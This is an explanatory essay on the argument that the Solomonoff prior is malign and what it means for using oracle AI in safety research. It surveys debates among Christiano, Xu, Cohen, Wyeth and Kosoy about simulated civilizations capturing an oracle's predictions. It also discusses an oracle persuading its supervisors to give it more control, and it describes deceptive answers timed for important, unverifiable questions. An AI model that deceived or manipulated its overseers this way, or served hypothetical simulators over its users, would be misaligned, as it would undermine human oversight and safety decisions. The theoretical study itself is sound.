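# Malign simulation hypotheses and the use of oracle AI for safety research

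## Oracles, predictors and the universal prior

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. Researchers have proposed oracles as a safer alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, and some would use them for AI safety research. One objection to that plan comes from the theory of ideal prediction. A predictor weighs many possible explanations of its data, and some may contain agents who have reasons to supply accurate predictions for a long time and then a false one when it matters. Such an explanation is called a malign hypothesis.

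### Why build a system that only answers

A system with a single output channel has few ways to do damage directly, and people decide what to do with each answer. In *Re: Passive AI*, an early mailing-list post, Nick Bostrom argued that a wise user could begin with questions whose answers make the later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but would presumably have built a dangerous world-changing AI anyway. Bostrom also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to build a friendly AI of that power. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which he later wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, examines methods of controlling an oracle and finds serious difficulties even in so narrow a design.

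Most of the difficulties arise because people read the answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined system could, if sufficiently knowledgeable, trick or persuade its supervisors into giving it more control. An answer can also help bring about what it predicts, as when a forecast that a stock will rise leads investors to bid up the price. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that when several answers would each come true once announced, a predictor scored on what actually happens can in principle choose the one that gives it the lowest loss. These problems concern an oracle's goals or its scoring, but malign hypotheses would be a problem even for a predictor with no goals, because they are among the explanations it weighs.

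A developer might ask an oracle to "predict the report this research team would write after a month", or ask it "is this training method safe?". In the terms of LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the first request calls for a "predictor", which takes a body of data and returns probabilities for future data, and the second calls for a "question-answerer". The entry warns that a question-answerer can be hard to tell apart from an "advisor", a system that works out what people ought to do. The second request shows why, since a developer who asks whether a training method is safe usually wants to know whether to use it.

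### What people would say and what is true

The two requests also have different standards of correctness. A perfect answer to the first is whatever the team would write, mistakes included. If a month of work would leave the team wrongly convinced that a training method is safe, an accurate prediction of its report will include that conclusion. The developer can eventually compare the predicted report with a real one. The second request has a true answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the developer can't easily check it. The only comparable test is to use the method and see whether something goes wrong.

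In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) build a strategy on the first kind of request. They treat a large language model as a predictor of observations, like a system trained to predict what a camera will show. The camera comparison comes from an earlier thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera image does not change, so a system that predicts camera images perfectly may never reveal the theft. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that collected its training text. Users can ask what text would appear under some condition, but they cannot directly ask whether that text is right.

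In the same work, Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued by saying that no single solution exists, which is a fair guess at what an article with that title would contain. When they relabelled the heading as a technical report from ARC, a safety research organisation, the model produced a text that announced a full solution. This was a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem, and they point out that it was not necessarily even the model's best attempt. They therefore propose choosing conditions under which people would do good work, such as a capable team with plenty of time and no AI systems contributing to the text, and asking for the output of those people. The answer is then about as trustworthy as the imagined team, provided the predictor is in fact predicting that team.

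Other researchers want a system that can handle the second request. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, which an earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), placed in the line of older oracle proposals. The training data presents an ordinary sentence as a claim that somebody made, along with the author and the date. Only measurements, executed computations, proven statements and hypotheses appear in plain factual form. So if an engineer writes that a training method is safe, the system takes as given only that the engineer wrote it. It treats "the method is safe" as a hidden variable, one possible cause of the engineer's sentence, and has to estimate the probability that it is true.

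This gives the developer a way to pose the second request without asking what people would say about it. It is less clear whether the reply would be true. Bengio and colleagues specify what a method for separating claims from facts must achieve, but they do not supply a finished algorithm. They also assume that factual variables will keep their intended meaning in fields where the data contain few direct measurements, and they say that experiments must test this assumption. The safety of new training methods seems to be one of those fields.

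### Predicting with a mixture of hypotheses

Scientist AI is meant to approximate Bayesian prediction, which is also the starting point for the theory of malign hypotheses. A Bayesian predictor has a list of hypotheses, each a complete rule that gives a probability for every possible next observation. Each hypothesis begins with a weight, the prior, which expresses how plausible it is before any data arrive. The prediction is the weighted average of what the hypotheses predict. After each observation, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

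For example, a team announces every Friday whether its main experiment worked, and a predictor has three hypotheses about the results. The "steady" hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9 to success each week. The "coin" hypothesis always assigns 0.5. The "switch" hypothesis assigns 0.9 for the first four weeks and 0.1 from the fifth week on. In this example, the experiment works five weeks in a row.

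| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Weight after four successes | Weight after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 68.6% | 92.9% |
| Coin | 30% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Switch | 20% | 27.5% | 4.1% |

Before the first week, the predictor puts the chance of success at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 78%. Four successes nearly eliminate the coin hypothesis, but the ratio of steady's weight to switch's stays at five to two because both have made the same predictions. Their predictions first differ in week five. Although the experiment has never failed, the mixture now gives success only a 66% chance, because switch predicts failure and holds 27.5% of the weight. One more success cuts that weight to about 4%.

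*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a survey and critique of the field, gives a short proof that limits how far a mixture like this can fall behind any hypothesis on its list. The log loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On any sequence of observations, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any single hypothesis on the list by at most −log *w*, where *w* is the starting weight of that hypothesis. The steady hypothesis started at one half, so with logarithms to base 2 the mixture can never fall more than 1 bit behind it. After the five successes it is about 0.89 bits behind, and part of that gap comes from the week when the switch hypothesis pulled the forecast down.

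### The universal prior

The illustration used three hypotheses, but an oracle needs far more. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis usually gets a starting weight of 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048. This weighting is called the universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the rule with coin flips. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024. The prior favours simple explanations without ruling out any computable one.

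Program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other. Two universal machines can imitate each other with a translating program of fixed length, so their measures of complexity differ by at most a constant. But that constant can be large, and Sterkenburg stresses that changing the machine can shift the measured complexity of a given sequence by any amount.

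With these weights, the guarantee for mixtures turns into a statement about complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter give it first for a deterministic world, one with no randomness in it. At each step, take the probability that the predictor failed to put on the symbol that actually came next, and add up these shortfalls over all time:

Σ (1 − probability given to the actual next symbol) ≤ *K* ln 2

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the whole sequence, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the shortfalls add up to at most 693. A prediction that gives the right symbol less than even odds adds more than 0.5 to the total, so the predictor can make at most 1,386 predictions that bad, even over an infinite sequence. For sequences generated by a random process, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of squared differences between the predictor's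 probabilities and the true ones is at most *K* ln 2 plus a constant, where *K* is now the complexity of the true process. The bound limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur.

It also assumes that the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers, a condition called realizability. For the universal prior, this means that some computable process generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a very weak assumption, since every physical system they know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about nature, and one that is hard to evaluate. The realizability assumption is much stronger for a learner that considers fewer hypotheses. If the team's experiment had worked on alternate Fridays, none of the three hypotheses in the example would have been true, and no amount of data would have added the right one.

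Nobody can run this predictor, because finding the weights requires knowing which programs output the data seen so far. Some programs keep running without printing anything, and no general procedure can tell whether such a program will eventually print the right thing. A second argument, which Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, shows that better engineering would not help, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by repeatedly writing down whichever next bit the predictor gives no more than a 50% chance. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 50%.

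Theorists still use the universal prior as an idealization. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. Searching every possible continuation to the end of the game would give optimal play, but no computer will ever complete that search. Even so, a program that searched smaller trees using rough rules of thumb beat the world champion in 1997. The idealization also lets theorists studying oracles ask what a predictor with unlimited computing power would believe, without first guessing which hypotheses it would think of.

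Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's ideal predictor offers much insight into machine learning. With a suitable choice of universal machine, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, and every such approximation lacks the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. His objection weakens any direct inference from the universal prior to a trained system, but not the reasoning about the ideal predictor itself. Designers also still aim at Bayesian targets. Bengio and colleagues, for example, measure the safety of Scientist AI relative to the posterior, and leave open whether that posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

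A list of every program includes programs that simulate entire worlds with inhabitants. According to the malign-prior argument, some of those inhabitants could work out that a predictor is considering their world as an explanation of its data. They could then make their world's output match the data until a false answer would serve them. Under this argument, the oracle's past accuracy would not warn a developer who asks it for the research team's report or a verdict on the training method. This leaves open what limits the harm that adversarial hypotheses inside a predictor can do.

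## How a simulation hypothesis could come to control a prediction

The "switch" hypothesis in the Friday example made good predictions for four weeks and bad ones from the fifth, because its rule included the change. Coding such a change makes a program longer, and the universal prior gives longer programs less weight. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some hypotheses could switch in the same way without code for the change. Their programs only describe a world with simple laws. Agents evolve in that world and choose to supply accurate predictions for a long time and then a false one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) expanded the argument and collected objections to it. Most of the later dispute is about how many bits such a hypothesis needs compared with the true one.

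### From a short program to a false answer

Very short programs can generate rich worlds. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules, and programmers competing to write the shortest code have fitted those rules into 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that might eventually lead to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals and print its state. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a world with intelligent agents. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the weakest part of the estimate. Xu's evidence is that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever and that a 12-cell pattern in a related game can copy itself, and neither is close to intelligence. But the universal prior puts no limit on running time, so the program can run for as long as life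 needs to evolve and take control of most of its world.

A program for some other world could be the shortest way to predict data from ours. Xu compares this to a programming language in which programmers must type every character of code ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. The language also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest version of almost any long program uses that command and puts everything else in quotation marks, even though this means going through a second language.

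Suppose a predictor has to guess what a person will type next. One candidate program simulates the person and their surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from its beginning and then locates the person's keyboard. The third may be the shortest, because the universe probably had a simpler starting state than the Earth did, although finding the keyboard takes a complicated instruction. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types. This program might be shorter still if that universe has simple laws and its inhabitants find the keyboard for themselves.

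The inhabitants might do this to influence decisions in another world. If they discover that their own world has simple physics, they can infer that a short program generates it, and therefore that it has some weight in the universal prior. If people in the other world use that prior to make decisions, the inhabitants can affect those decisions through the output of the program that generates their own world. They may want resources in the other world, or want its people to build something that shares their values. Christiano pointed out that even if only one civilization in 1,000 would make this choice, specifying a world with such a civilization adds only about 10 bits to the description, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

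To act on the plan, the agents have to control an output channel. Any program that generates a world and prints something needs a rule for reading bits from that world, such as "print the state of this cell at every millionth step". The agents cannot see the rule, but they can work out which rules are short and take control of the places those rules would read. To decide what to write there, they look for worlds where people use the universal prior for important decisions and work out what data the predictor in such a world will have received. They then write that data into the channel.

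The predictor now has a hypothesis that matches everything it has observed. The weight of this hypothesis rises relative to every hypothesis that has made wrong predictions, but not relative to the true hypothesis, which has matched the data equally well, just as switch only kept pace with steady for four weeks. When an important question arrives, the agents write the answer that serves them. If their hypothesis has most of the weight then, the oracle gives their answer, which is a captured prediction.

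One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one which only predicts correctly. Xu replies that no part of the program describes the turn. The program contains the laws, the starting state and the reading rule, and the agents adopt the plan because it serves their goals. This answers the objection as stated, but only some worlds contain agents who would adopt the plan and aim it at this particular predictor, and singling out those worlds takes bits.

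### The simulators' side of the story

Christiano later retold the argument as a story about people who come to suspect that they live inside someone else's thinking about the universal prior. Their civilization has lasted an extremely long time and understands its physics completely. A Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with only 22 internal states generates their whole world. They have simulated enormous numbers of other civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior in terms of Turing machines, so they see these machines as a quirk of how some civilizations do computer science. When their physics turns out to be a tiny Turing machine, they therefore take it as a clue about why they exist.

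They spend a tiny fraction of their resources following it up. They could even decide at random, with a 1% probability of going ahead, which would add only about 7 bits to the length of the hypothesis. They study which civilizations use a prior that favours their world, what decisions those civilizations face and how they connect the prior to their sensors. They can't find out which reading rule applies to their own world, so they prepare for many at once. They run high-energy experiments that would never occur naturally, arrange matter in star-sized clumps that spell out the data, and build vast numbers of cameras, without ever learning whether any of this has worked.

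Other civilizations might do the same with opposite goals, and then their influence could cancel out. Xu suggests that this need not discourage them. A hundred equally influential worlds could each act with a probability of 1%, so each would get about a hundredth of the resources on average. Different civilizations may also care about different decisions. Christiano thinks they would probably bargain early on to avoid wasting effort on competition. These replies depend on civilizations coordinating with others they can never contact, and it is far from clear that they could.

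### Counting the bits

The argument depends on program lengths, and nobody knows the real ones, so the numbers in this example are invented to show how the comparison works. The direct hypothesis takes 300 bits, of which 200 specify the physics of our world, including its starting state, and 100 locate the sensor that supplies the oracle's data. The simulation hypothesis takes 270 bits, of which 200 specify the physics of the simulators' world, 20 specify a channel they control, 10 specify their choice to interfere, and 40 pick out this prediction among the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) that they want to influence.

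| Part of the program | Direct hypothesis | Simulation, 2⁴⁰ targets | Simulation, 2⁸⁰ targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Locating the sensor | 100 | none | none |
| Output channel | none | 20 | 20 |
| Choosing to interfere | none | 10 | 10 |
| Picking this prediction | none | 40 | 80 |
| **Total bits** | **300** | **270** | **310** |
| Starting weight relative to the direct hypothesis | 1 | about 1 billion | about 1/1,000 |

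With 2⁴⁰ targets, the simulation hypothesis is 30 bits shorter than the direct one and starts with about a billion times its weight. This ratio stays the same as long as both hypotheses predict correctly, so a long record of accurate answers does not reduce it. In some safer designs, the malign-to-true ratio also affects how often the system has to consult a human. The two hypotheses would have equal weight at 2⁷⁰ targets. With 2⁸⁰ targets, the simulation hypothesis is 10 bits longer and has almost no effect on the answer.

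The simulation column has no entry for the physics of our world because the simulators discover our world for themselves. The program only has to single out the prediction they chose. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes at length an account by Wei Dai, who considers two worlds with the same laws but different starting conditions. Each program consists of the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the place that supplies the data. The program doesn't have to specify the simulators' technology and plans, because these develop from the starting conditions.

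In the example, most of the simulators' advantage comes from the difference between the 100 bits needed to locate a sensor and the 40 bits needed to pick a prediction. The direct hypothesis must specify one sensor in an entire universe, most of which interests no one, while the simulators choose only among predictions worth influencing. Xu guesses at two sources of this saving. The version of the prior in use may give the simulators' world a large weight in only one universe in a million, or one in a billion, so ignoring the others saves 20 to 30 bits. Perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence, which saves another 10. Simulators would therefore concentrate on the answers that matter most, and an oracle's record on routine questions would be weak evidence of its reliability on an important one.

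However, a program might make the same saving without any simulators. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who criticised the argument in 2021, proposed a program that searches possible worlds for data on which important decisions depend, and outputs that data honestly. He guessed that it would take 30 bits. He allowed 96 bits for the simulators, 66 more than for the honest program: 18 for agents to emerge, 18 for them to do so before the output starts, 40 for a good guess about the channel, 15 for deciding to use it and 5 for deciding to lie.

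Christiano thought that Cohen had compared the wrong programs. If a program can search worlds for important decisions, another can search them for signals that a civilization has built to be found, and he expected the second search to be simpler to describe. Cohen agreed that this would considerably reduce the number of bits the simulators needed, and lowered his estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25. He still thought that the two searches would probably differ by only 8 to 15 bits. They did not settle the disagreement, and probably could not have, because neither had a program to measure.

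### What a false answer costs the simulators

The simulators' lead in bits also determines how many times they can lie. Suppose their hypothesis gives the true outcome of a question a probability of 1/1,024. When the questioner observes that outcome, the hypothesis loses 10 bits relative to a direct hypothesis that predicted it with certainty. Three such answers eliminate a lead of 30 bits. In a comment on Xu's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the usual guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor rule out lasting malign influence, because with enough data, any hypothesis that keeps predicting worse than the best one loses its weight. He noted that the guarantees do not hold when the world depends on the predictor's output, because such a world is no longer computable.

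Christiano replied that people never learn the right answer to some important questions. If the simulators lie only about those, the predictor never receives the data that would count against the simulation hypothesis, so that hypothesis keeps its lead. The bound on a mixture's log loss is consistent with this, because it applies only to data the predictor receives. In the invented example, it allows the predictor's loss on those data to exceed the direct hypothesis's by up to 300 bits. Wentworth's argument therefore works for an oracle if every important answer is later checked against an observation and the questioner can survive the early mistakes.

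### Whether the simulators could find the channel

Cohen's main objection in 2021 concerned the 20 bits for the output channel. He pictured a Turing machine that holds the simulated world on its work tapes and has an output tape it can only write to. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants' observations carry no information about what the machine prints. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0. Cohen concluded that a place that looks special to the inhabitants, such as the first live cell in a Game of Life grid, is no more likely than any other to control the output.

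Cohen allowed the inhabitants only one inference, that if somebody is still using their world to make predictions, its output must have matched a real stream of data so far. Their best way to keep the simulation going is then to carry on as normal, because lying would end it. Cohen expected most inhabitants to oppose risking their world for a slight chance of influencing another. Christiano instead considered a situation in which the channel has not yet output anything when the simulators start to use it. He also thought that people would reason about the simulators' world without running it in full, so there would be no simulation to switch off.

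Christiano answered that the simulators do not need to know the reading rule. Suppose they encode the data in photons of two frequencies, one for 0 and the other for 1. A machine that reads the frequencies the wrong way round outputs the wrong data and loses its weight almost immediately. Machines that read them correctly keep their weight, and only those machines affect the prediction. The direct hypothesis also needs an unlikely reading rule, because very few ways of extracting bits from a universe pick out one camera on one planet. The relevant comparison is between the share of rules that read this camera and the share that read something the simulators control.

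Christiano believes that the simulators' share is far larger, because they can repeat the same data in many places and formats, while nobody built the camera to be easy to read from outside the universe. The simulators' one real disadvantage, in his view, is that they appear late in history, in a world where much more is going on. Xu's essay considers a related objection, that agents who evolve late can't control what a simple rule reads at the beginning of time. Xu points out that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a program can start reading late without becoming much longer. The direct hypothesis also has to start late, since our universe existed for billions of years before it contained any cameras.

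Christiano seems to be right about the symmetry between 0 and 1. It halves the chances of both the simulators and the direct hypothesis, so the ratio between them does not change. Cohen later accepted that total ignorance was too strong a description, because inhabitants who write a particular string into their world make it slightly more likely that the string will appear in the output. He still considered their influence extremely limited. The remaining disagreement is about the number of bits, which matters a great deal. If a channel in the invented example took 60 bits instead of 20, the simulation hypothesis would trail by 10 bits even with only 2⁴⁰ targets.

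### What the simulators would have to compute

The universal prior is not computable, and the simulators live inside a program, so the blogger nostalgebraist asked how they could search for worlds in which people use it. No computable world contains anyone who uses the exact prior, and a program cannot simulate a world that is not computable. The simulators could study people who use a computable substitute, but their actions affect the universal prior itself and may not affect the substitute in the same way. People who need answers would probably also choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that runs a whole universe before it prints anything is very slow.

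If the substitute works by running many programs, including the one that generates the simulators' world, the simulators face a further problem. They would have to simulate themselves, and the simulation would run more slowly than they live. By the time it reached the question they wanted to influence, they might already have produced the relevant part of their output.

One reply was that the simulators need only a rough understanding. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess how officials will weigh the advice and exploit those habits without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist answered that a rough understanding may not be enough when a system contains itself. The simulators' approximation would contain a cruder approximation, which would contain an even cruder one, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small from one level to the next.

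Christiano's version partly avoids this problem because nobody runs the prior. An AI reasons about what the universal prior would predict, much as mathematicians prove things about objects they can't compute, and the simulators reason about that AI. But the simulators have a motive to interfere only if the AI's conclusions depend on what the simulators would actually do. Christiano acknowledged that the whole argument fails if no civilization reasons this way. He has also said that the universal prior might be benign on real data if good predictions require an exact simulation of history that takes a great deal of computation. Both possibilities would increase the number of bits needed for "choosing to interfere", to which the example assigned only 10.

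### Disregarding simulation hypotheses

A developer would have trouble writing a rule that tells the oracle to ignore any hypothesis in which it is being deceived from another world. The malign program contains laws of physics, a starting state and a reading rule, and none of these identifies it as malign. A rule against programs that contain intelligent agents would also exclude the true hypothesis, since our own world contains them. The oracle also cannot wait for its hypotheses to look suspicious. A commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that "my beliefs are out to get me" is itself a belief, and the oracle would need its prior to arrive at it.

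Xu discusses a different precaution, in which a hard-to-simulate detail of history determines the universal machine that defines the prior. Simulators who could not work out the detail would not know which predictors favoured their world, so they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by ignoring the rest. The precaution fails if some simulators have enough computing power to reproduce the history easily, or if civilizations can coordinate to cover all the possible machines between them.

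An agent with goals can act as though it were outside any simulation, because its choices matter far more if that is true. Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes what can happen when people instead ask an oracle only for probabilities. Humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether its President will, in ten years, approve of going to war with an alien civilization or of giving in to its demands. Ordinary reasoning favors war. But the oracle concludes that it is probably in a small simulation, because simulators can make many copies of such a moment with few resources. It estimates what typical simulators would want, decides that their values resemble the aliens', and expects them to show it a satisfied President only if humanity gives in. Its answer therefore leads humanity to give in, although the oracle has never tried to deceive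 anyone.

Matolcsi attributes this mainly to the question being asked. People care about the consequences in the case where their decision shapes a real future, but if they ask only for a probability, a large number of simulations that need few resources to run can outweigh that case. He claims that the argument about the universal prior is a special case of this simpler one, with description length replacing the number of simulations.

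The two arguments lead to the same kind of false answer, but it makes a considerable difference whether simulations are weighted by number or by description length. A trillion copies help Matolcsi's simulators because his oracle counts them. Under the universal prior, picking out one copy among a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, so all of them together have roughly the weight of a single copy that needs no such pointer. Wyeth similarly says that a civilization running a trillion simulations does not get a trillion times the weight. Matolcsi's argument extends the worry to oracles that reason about simulations without using the universal prior, but the bits still have to be counted for a predictor whose weights come from program length.

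A malign simulation hypothesis can explain why an AI finds itself at a point suitable for this kind of attack. It explains much less of what the AI's users observe, because they are not in that position. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy once thought that if the simulation hypothesis really has a billion times the weight of the direct one, perhaps people should believe it too, and the oracle would be making no mistake. She withdrew the idea after coming to accept this difference between the AI and its users.

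Kosoy illustrated the difference in a review posted under Xu's essay. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a patch of seawater. It works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would want to simulate a being in its position, and it decides to serve them instead of the wizards. A milkmaid would have no reason to conclude this, since nobody would gain much by simulating her. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer who loses his home to the aliens makes the same complaint, and the oracle answers that the farmer probably does not exist.

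### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to be sceptical of the malign-prior argument for much the same reason that Kosoy once held and later abandoned. He thought the universal prior handled evidence properly, so if it gave substantial weight to the possibility of a simulation, people should too, and there was no attack to worry about. In his 2025 essay, he reports that conversations with several researchers at a conference, including Kosoy, changed his mind. He had known that Solomonoff's predictor does not expect to be running on a computer, but he had not seen the implications.

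The predictor's hypotheses are programs that produce a stream of data. The prior treats streams that reach a machine built to make predictions no differently from streams that come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. A sensible reasoner would take for granted that the data come from a sensor attached to something intelligent, because anything that makes predictions about our universe must be a physical part of it. Since the prior does not include this assumption, the direct hypothesis has to use bits to specify it.

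Wyeth calls the world that uses the prior Predictoria and the world that simulates it Adversaria. Adversaria's inhabitants want to influence only decision-makers, so their simulations already leave out the stars and the dust clouds, and most of the pointer to the right planet needs no extra bits. Wyeth does not know whether specifying Adversaria's physics takes more bits than this saves, but he thinks it can't take many more, since specifying intelligence takes little extra description in a world full of intelligent life. He now sees no obvious flaw in the argument's logic. He adds that he could have taken it seriously sooner by noticing that the predictor starts from a false assumption about itself, because a security-minded engineer would expect somebody to be able to exploit that.

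Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. He lists what Adversaria would need:

- Its laws have to be simple to compute.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program specified intelligence directly, it could use the same bits to point to the predictor in Predictoria and leave Adversaria out.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a simulation at a very late time may be too long.
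- Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing worlds they can never reach, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need a large amount of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other worlds like theirs, although computable worlds may find it difficult to reason about each other.

Predictoria must also be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. Its predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria, which is presumably difficult and can only be done approximately.

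Very late times can sometimes be specified briefly, as Xu observed. A program could also start reading when an unusual pattern appears at some location, so a civilization could take as long as it liked before transmitting. Its inhabitants would still need a motive to transmit, and they would still have to give up computing power for a benefit they could never observe.

Wyeth also expects Adversaria's weight to fall over time. Wei Dai had suggested that the simulators could stop each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from an untouched copy, so that the simulations' combined weight would never fall. Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time. Each one that passes without interference is evidence against the simulators, and a predictor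 in Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere. But Wyeth accepts that the threat might affect predictions for many years before then, especially around important decisions.

Wyeth compares the argument to a case for believing in God. A person who finds it surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock might conclude that another thinking being created the universe and takes a personal interest in them. They might then try to work out what this creator wants, in case it overturns the natural order to punish them. Wyeth first thought that Solomonoff's predictor would reject this reasoning because the creator makes the theory more complicated. He now thinks the predictor would give it more weight than people do, since it really would have assigned a low probability to being inside a robot. A physical robot could only run an approximation of the predictor, and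 he does not know whether the argument applies to approximations. If he had to guess, he would say the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

Kosoy is more worried, and argues in her review that the attack needs only three conditions, none of them unique to Solomonoff's predictor. The system must prefer simple explanations, its hypotheses must refer directly to its own observations, and it must be able to reason about what kinds of civilizations exist. She expects any sufficiently powerful AI to meet the first condition and would rather not rely on an AI failing the third, so she has worked on removing the second. Her alternative framework omits the instructions that connect a hypothesis's physics to the AI's observations, which removes much of the malign hypotheses' advantage. Christiano agrees that it removes one advantage but doubts that it solves the problem.

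In a comment on Xu's essay, Christiano himself wrote that he does not expect the problem to matter much in practice. The danger arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses. He thinks a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its computing power poorly, and that developers have other reasons to avoid building such a system.

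## What a few false answers could do to safety research

Simulators who controlled an oracle's predictions would need only a few lies to do harm. A safety project makes a small number of decisions that it can't reverse, such as whether to use a new training method on its most capable system. A false answer that affects one of those decisions could outweigh thousands of accurate answers to other questions. The guarantees for ideal predictors limit the total error over all questions, so an oracle can satisfy them and still answer the few most important questions wrongly.

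### How many lies the error bound allows

Suppose the shortest program for the true process is 1,000 bits long. The mixture's total log loss can then exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most 1,000 bits. Suppose also that a malign hypothesis holds 99% of the weight when an important question arrives, and that its simulators confidently give a false answer. The true hypothesis holds the other 1%, so the mixture gives the true answer a probability of 0.01. If the questioner later observes the truth, the mixture loses −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. The 1,000-bit limit therefore allows about 150 such false answers.

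No single hypothesis could supply all 150 false answers. A hypothesis that gives a false answer assigns no probability to what actually happened, so it loses all its weight once the truth comes out. Another malign hypothesis must then hold 99% of the remaining weight to supply the next one. For this to happen 150 times, the true hypothesis must start with at most 0.01¹⁵⁰ = 10⁻³⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the weight. The number of false answers therefore depends on how heavily the malign hypotheses outweigh the true one.

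In the invented example of program lengths, the simulators led the direct hypothesis by 30 bits. The table compares that lead with the full budget. Each row assumes that malign hypotheses with the stated share of the weight give the same false answer, then lose that weight once the correct answer is known.

| Malign share of the weight at each lie | Bits lost per lie | Lies within 1,000 bits | Lies within a 30-bit lead |
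|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 301 | 9 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 150 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 100 | 3 |

The real figures could be very different. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about imitation learning, Christiano guessed that a correct model of a human would start with a weight below 2 to the power −10¹⁴. A weight that small would allow about 15 trillion lies. Cohen replied that most rival hypotheses would fail on the first paragraph of ordinary data, after which the important quantity is the ratio of malign to true weight. He also thought the malign programs were probably longer than the true one. Christiano said he would not be surprised if the malign programs had a 100-bit lead when the models were a trillion bits long. That lead would be enough for 15 lies at 99%.

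They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many malign hypotheses to give false answers at the same few valuable moments, so that exposing one false answer would eliminate a large group of them. Christiano thought that competent simulators would avoid any moment when they expected to be caught.

All these figures are for a full mixture of hypotheses. Cohen pointed out that the guarantee is much weaker for a predictor that always follows its single highest-ranked hypothesis. If the truth starts with a weight of one in a billion, nearly a billion hypotheses could rank above it, and each could be wrong once at a different time. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains a similar count for an agent that acts on the universal prior, and a conjecture that a far better bound exists. Christiano expects efficient algorithms to run only one hypothesis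 most of the time, so the weaker guarantee may be the relevant one in practice.

A long record of observations can lower the bound on prediction errors. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of a data stream that repeats one random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound allows about 6.3 million errors, one for each bit in the image. The paper's bound allows only a small constant number, because the first copy contains everything needed to predict the rest. But the record does not reduce a malign hypothesis's lead. The new bound also holds only up to an unspecified constant, which could easily be 30 bits or more.

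Chernov and colleagues add that nothing useful can be said about how accurate the universal predictor is at a particular moment. With independent samples from a simple distribution, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A developer who has one crucial question for an oracle has no comparable assurance about the answer.

### Errors at chosen moments

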